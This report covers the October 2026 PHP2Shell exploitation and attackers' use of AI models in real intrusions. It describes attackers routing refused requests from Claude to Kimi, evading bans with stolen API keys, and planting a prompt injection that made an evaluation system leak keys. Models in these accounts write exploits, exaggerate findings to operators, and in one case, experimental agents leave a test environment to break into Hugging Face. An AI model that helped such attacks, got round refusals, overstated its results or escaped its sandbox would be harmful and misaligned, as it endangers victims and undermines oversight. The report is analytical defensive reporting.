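Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before PHP's announcement and millions by that night. TechRadar's *What is PHP2Shell and what does it mean for you* quotes Amazon as saying that PHP2Shell was being "broadly exploited in the wild". However, TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon was still examining whether the exploits it had recorded would have worked. Cloudflare's figures cover only attempts, and WIRED reported on 24 October that the foundation had seen no successful exploitation.

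Adel Karimi, who leads threat detection at the AI search company Perplexity, provided the first public proof that day. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports that attackers had run commands 35 times on three of his decoy servers. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. Karimi had deliberately given the attackers favourable conditions, so his results show that the attack could work outside a laboratory but not how often it would work on ordinary servers. On 25 October, someone broke into an unpatched server whose owner had publicly offered a Bitcoin prize for doing so. The server had been online for about 19 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*.

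By then, attackers had also hit real organisations. The security company Dream discovered that they had broken into Palo Alto Networks firewalls on 23 and 24 October. The firewalls' management pages run on PHP, and the attackers gained full control of the machines by combining PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw called Fragnesia. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* explains that reports of the number of victims vary because some count only the 24 firewalls, while others include an internal management server.

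Three of the 25 machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers stole login credentials there and tried to create hidden accounts, but Dream couldn't establish whether the later steps succeeded. It suspects a group linked to China but hasn't named one.

On 24 October, the foundation said it knew of no successful attacks. Some had already taken place, but Dream did not uncover the campaign until the next day, so the foundation could say this truthfully. On 27 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. It named no victims, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*.

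Palo Alto Networks confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October and said the campaign affected about 0.02% of its installed devices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell against the same make of firewall, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026).

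Check Point, another maker of security devices, reported attacks on its gateways from 30 October. The attackers installed backdoors and used destructive tools against servers that host virtual machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities*.

In mid-November, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly involving Palo Alto firewalls, and reported that some experts considered the threat overblown. That fairly describes the known damage to ordinary websites at the time. But Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, warned in Information Age that compromises are often confirmed only weeks or months later, after investigators finish their work.

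### Why the attack is hard to repeat on another server

To exploit PHP2Shell, an attacker has to know where certain things are in the server's memory. Those positions depend on the exact version and build of PHP, so no single exploit works on every server. Most servers also randomise the positions, which is one of the standard defences in the ExploitGym tests. But by 23 October, researchers at the security company VulnCheck had combined the two flaws into an exploit that got around the randomisation.

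These requirements help explain why attackers compromised firewalls before ordinary websites. Websites use many combinations of PHP, web server and operating system, while every firewall of a given model and version runs the same software. Dream says the attackers obtained the firewalls' software, worked out the memory positions for nine versions and tested their exploit in a laboratory. Even so, Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that only about 10% of their attempts succeeded. They had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls on the internet to 240 likely targets, so a 10% success rate was enough to compromise 24.

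Some websites may be almost as uniform as the firewalls, because hosting companies and Linux distributions install the same build of PHP on many servers. An attacker who adapted the exploit to one popular build could reuse it on other servers that run that build.

A server's configuration also affects the danger. PHP's advisory lists settings that block some routes of attack, but only an update closes them all. Palo Alto's customers could restrict the management page to trusted internal addresses. Allowing access from only one dedicated machine lowered the severity score from 9.2 to 5.2, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls*. These restrictions mattered because Palo Alto didn't expect to have fixes for some versions until 29 or 30 October, so PHP2Shell was still effectively a zero-day for owners of those devices a week after PHP had released its patch.

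Web application firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a site, gave many sites some protection. Cloudflare activated its rules about nine hours before the disclosure, including for customers on its free plan. But these attacks are difficult to filter because, as Fastly explains, the attacker aims to make a request fail at a precise moment, so there is no fixed text to search for. Rules can recognise known ways of doing this, but Cloudflare saw attackers changing their requests to get past them.

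### Counts of exposed servers

VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them reported a version that the PHP project no longer supports. Neither figure is a count of vulnerable servers.

An address can host hundreds of websites, and one large website can use many addresses. Origo reports that only about 3.8 million of the 5.1 million had an open network port through which an attacker might reach them. Some of the 758,000 may have been safe after the patch, because a Linux distribution can fix an old version without changing its version number. But the figure leaves out servers that hide their version and servers running supported versions that their owners hadn't updated. Another 85,000 addresses ran the newest releases available before 21 October, which were also vulnerable.

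The internet-scanning company Censys gives much higher figures, probably because it counts installations or services instead of addresses. It found 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October. Four weeks later, more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break*. If these figures are comparable, administrators fixed fewer than ten million in that time. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that version numbers had proved unreliable and that external scans led security teams to both overestimate and underestimate their exposure.

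Unsupported versions will probably remain at risk the longest. PHP 8.1 and older no longer receive regular updates. The PHP project still published minimal fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, but only as source code that someone has to compile and install. It published none for versions 5.4 to 7.3, so sites running those must upgrade or buy patches from a vendor. Upgrading can be difficult if an old site depends on features that newer versions have removed. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

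Unsupported versions also stop changing, so an exploit adapted to one can keep working for years. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, although attackers could exploit them only on servers with unusual settings. The security company Depthfirst had used AI models to find one of the critical flaws. PHP 8.2 will lose support on 31 December 2026, and its users will then have to upgrade to keep receiving fixes.

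### Whether the early attackers used AI

Amazon traced the attempt of 17 October only to an anonymising network, and there is no public evidence that the attacker used AI. But Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that many of the exploits that appeared online around the disclosure were "vibe coded", meaning that people had a model write them with little checking. He also said that most public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems. AI may therefore have increased the number of attempts much more than the number of break-ins.

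Some of that traffic didn't come from attackers. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third were labeled as defensive checks. Attackers could use the same label, so the true share of defensive checks is unknown.

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a small test in which a researcher gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated server running MediaWiki. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 got the exploit to run locally but failed against the remote server after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first step. With only one target, the test can't establish a reliable ranking, but it suggests that the best models could already do the adaptation that had stopped most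 attackers. The test didn't measure whether the models could have built an exploit from the patch.

The group that attacked the firewalls had installed two AI tools, which Dream found among the group's files: Claude Code and a security tool configured to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. Help Net Security calls the campaign AI-assisted, while TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* concludes that it was probably not AI-powered. Both rely on the same evidence, which shows that the attackers had the tools but not which steps the models carried out. If the group relied on DeepSeek and Kimi models like those in Hacktron's test, its members probably did the hardest part of the adaptation themselves, but Claude Code could have given them access to a stronger model.

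## Attackers' use of AI models in real intrusions

Dream found AI tools among the files of the group that attacked the Palo Alto firewalls, but couldn't tell what the models had done. AI developers sometimes can, because they see the requests that attackers send to their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published some of the most detailed accounts of this use.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

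Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

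An operator chose each target, and software written by the group divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the target's network, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data they collected. The operator decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

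Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't explain the calculation. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much Claude added to the group's abilities, because a well-funded state group could have paid people to do the same work. The group probably saved a lot of labour and could attack more targets at once, but the estimate doesn't show whether the group broke into any network it couldn't have entered without Claude.

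Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often exaggerated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied mostly on free security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude also found flaws in the targets' systems, including one that allowed server-side request forgery, and wrote an exploit for it. If that flaw was in a company's own application, it may have been unknown until then, but it was a familiar type of flaw. Anthropic doesn't describe a zero-day in any widely used product.

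Outsiders can't check much of this account. Anthropic shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, but it named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other organisations could search for in their own records. Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold their names, but Anthropic could have published the attackers' addresses without identifying the victims. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its recommendation to use AI for defence, because it sells AI.

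### What Claude's misusers did in 2026

Anthropic's next major account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the previous one because it lists addresses or other traces for several groups.

| Group, as Anthropic describes it | Main ways in | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Phishing, stolen passwords | Took email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa |
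| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Mostly stolen passwords and access keys; cross-site scripting in one case | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Weak or stolen passwords, exposed control panels, automated exploits | Targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company |
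| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | A previously undocumented WordPress flaw, among others | Gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

*Cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report.*

The case most relevant to PHP sites is GTG-50029, an activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. A timing flaw in how WordPress handles reinstallation let the activist create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four websites. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude or the activist found the flaw.

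According to Anthropic, campaigns like this one would previously have required a team. That is plausible, since the activist also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. But Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the activist was beforehand, so the case is weaker evidence that a model can help a novice than that it can help one person do more.

GTG-10007 included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products day and night, test exploits on copies of the products in a laboratory and keep the ones that worked. It confirmed several new flaws in one major product and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in a month. The group also tried to attack the same types of device at government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't report that it used any of the new flaws to get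 into a government network.

Anthropic judged that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. Models helped attackers most by doing routine work faster. For example, ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours, without having to find a new flaw.

### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

Criminals have also prepared to use a new flaw on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check that many sites require after a password, so the attackers would still have needed a valid username and password.

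Google's researchers don't think the attackers used Gemini, but they have high confidence that some model helped find and exploit the flaw. The script contained tutorial-like explanations and an invented severity score, which are good signs that a model wrote it. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script.

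The type of flaw gives some further support. The developer had written an exception into the program based on a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Traditional scanners look for crashes and dangerous functions, so they would probably have missed it. A model can notice that one part of the code contradicts the purpose of another, though an experienced human reviewer can too.

Several criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets. Google told the program's developers about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. The criminals might have failed anyway, since mistakes in their implementation probably interfered with the exploit (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

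State groups also put a lot of effort into published vulnerabilities. Google found that APT45, a group linked to North Korea, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Google's researchers think building such a large collection of exploits would have been impractical without AI.

### From a patch to an attack with no operator

Attackers can also automate the comparison of patched and unpatched code to exploit known flaws. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system Google found on an exposed server. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without a person involved.

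The server also held stolen data, and judging by the victims, the operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. But Google hasn't published a verified number of break-ins, according to Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent*. The server is good evidence that the system could run unattended, but not of how often it succeeded, because the operator might have stolen some of the data by other means.

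The files included an analysis of access controls in Spectra, a WordPress plugin. Cybersecurity360 points out that the analysis doesn't prove the plugin had an exploitable flaw, and cautions against identifying the operator from the Russian comments in the configuration file.

The damage is clearer in a campaign against PaperCut, a program that companies and schools use to manage printing. Two flaws published in late August 2026 together let a stranger run commands on a PaperCut server. Researchers used AI to write working exploits in less than 24 hours. Clubic's *Google a repéré des pirates*, citing GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, reports that the campaign began four days after publication and took over 440 servers in 48 countries. The attacker gained control of the whole network at 12 of the victims, in one case within five minutes. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably built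 and tested the exploits with AI. The speed alone can't confirm this, because attackers have also exploited newly published flaws within four days without AI.

Google's figures suggest that known flaws account for most of the recent growth in attacks. Clubic reports that the number of vulnerabilities published and exploited nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August. The two comparisons cover different periods, and neither measures how many attackers used AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers are mainly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

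Attacks using the October PHP flaws may be another example. Attackers used PHP2Shell to obtain password hashes and multi-factor authentication secrets from a European government body, and there were signs that they had used AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). AI also created extra work for security teams, who had to check each of the hundreds of non-working PHP exploits that appeared after the patch.

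### The attacks on Latin American financial institutions

On 21 October 2026, the day PHP released its patches, The Information reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The report was based on research by Straiker, a security start-up, which says the group has been active since at least 2012 and had previously relied mainly on manual work and fixed scripts.

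CyberCartel gave each model a different job, according to SBS's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*. xAI's Grok collected information about the targets, four agents running on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model directed the operation. The system was built on PentAGI, a free framework for automated security testing that two of the groups in Anthropic's report also used.

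The group used both new and known weaknesses. DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı* reports that Straiker counted more than 200 vulnerabilities in the targets' websites and other systems, some of them previously undocumented. A flaw in one bank's own website can be undocumented because nobody has looked for it, so finding one is easier than finding a zero-day in PHP or WordPress. Straiker also found six backdoors and a database of 4,493 records, including passwords, 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers.

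The number of victims is unknown. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group stole passwords and other details from over 400 institutions, but other accounts describe these as targets. Straiker didn't say how many break-ins succeeded or how much money was taken, according to DonanımHaber. It also didn't name the banks. The Information examined records of sensitive data stolen from one institution, so at least part of the account has outside support. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) cautions that the accusations and the scale of the damage need independent confirmation.

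Trend Micro identified similar attacks by two groups that used AI agents against governments and financial organisations in several Latin American countries. One of the groups did so from late 2025. This makes Straiker's general account more credible but doesn't confirm its details.

South Korea had a comparable series of attacks in early October. Seven financial firms, including three of the country's largest banks, reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free AI system for security testing, on a server the attackers had probably used. The attackers looked for poorly protected systems used by contractors and loan agents, and probably tried passwords stolen elsewhere. The article mentions no new software flaw. In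 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX against organisations in many sectors since at least August.

### Refusals, classifiers and account bans

CyberCartel expected AI models to refuse some of its requests. If Claude refused, the group's system passed the request to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Kimi also refused, the system used attack code that the group had written in advance. A refusal therefore didn't end an attack, though it might have made it less effective.

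Developers train their models to refuse to help with attacks, but legitimate security testers ask for much the same help as criminals, and a model usually can't verify who is asking. GTG-1002, CyberCartel and some of the state groups in Google's report misrepresented the purpose of their work. A model that refused every such request would stop more attackers but be useless to people who test their own systems.

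Many developers also use classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies for signs of misuse. They can block a conversation even when the model would have complied, as OpenAI's filters did in most of the ExploitGym runs. Developers can monitor an account over time too, and notice an attack whose individual steps look harmless. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them, but the group had already broken into several networks. Anthropic says it has since improved its classifiers and is developing earlier detection.

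A ban works only until the attacker gets another account. Google found groups that registered accounts automatically and pooled access to Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Other attackers steal API keys. GTG-50029 ran for a month on stolen keys, switching between them so that its requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests. A developer that blocks a stolen key cuts off a paying customer as well as the attacker. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, saw thieves run up fraudulent charges on customers' accounts of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before the victims stopped the abuse.

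### Limits on the most capable models

Developers can also withhold their most capable models from the public. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview after finding that it could discover and exploit serious flaws on its own. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given trusted partners early access so they can strengthen their defences. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its cyber abilities and limits public access to them.

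Anthropic found no cyber operations that used its Mythos or Fable models in the period its September report covers. The limits on these models may have worked, although Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects. The criminal group GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

But every cyber operation in that report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, so stricter limits on Anthropic's strongest models would not have prevented any of them. Such limits also would not affect someone who runs an open-weight model privately, as attackers have already started doing. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that exploit_agent used both locally hosted and commercial models.

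Limits on models such as Astra therefore probably delay attackers rather than stop them. If open-weight models continue to trail by the four to seven months AISI estimated, defenders have about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can look for them with similar models. The delay is most useful for software such as PHP, where finding and exploiting a new flaw has required both expert users and the best available models. It does little to protect a site with an old, unpatched plugin, which attackers can exploit with a weaker model or without one.

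### Whether attackers have turned other people's agents on a server

All these attackers directed the models themselves. Anthropic's reports and Google's May report describe no case in which an attacker planted text that made someone else's agent exploit a third party's server, and press accounts of Google's November report mention none.

This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The owner of the attacked server would see requests from a company's agent and might never learn that a stranger's text had caused them. AI developers see only what their own models do, and they publish only some of the cases.

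GTG-50020 came closest. It planted instructions in a system that an AI company used to run automated evaluations, and the system revealed the passwords and keys it held, including the company's keys for models from several providers. The group then used those model keys to run attacks on the company and on unrelated targets at the company's expense. Over about four days, it attacked roughly 30 AI companies with similar methods.

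The injection worked against a real company and supplied the computing power for attacks on others. But the manipulated system only revealed secrets and didn't exploit another server. Anthropic says several other attackers also used prompt injection to steal keys from services that connect customers to AI models.

Stolen keys may help explain why examples of the joined attack are hard to find. An attacker with a key can instruct a model directly, at the key owner's expense and under the owner's name, without having to control an unfamiliar agent through planted text. The main drawback is that a key doesn't give access to the internal servers that a company's own agent can reach.

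Some groups have also manipulated coding assistants into introducing malicious software, according to Khaama Press's summary of Google's November report. Khaama Press doesn't say whether the groups used planted text or whether the software ended up on a public website.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities. They apparently did this without injected instructions, since Khaama Press mentions none in its account. Khaama Press also reports that California has since sued OpenAI, accusing it of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI denies this and says it has investigated the incident and strengthened its security.
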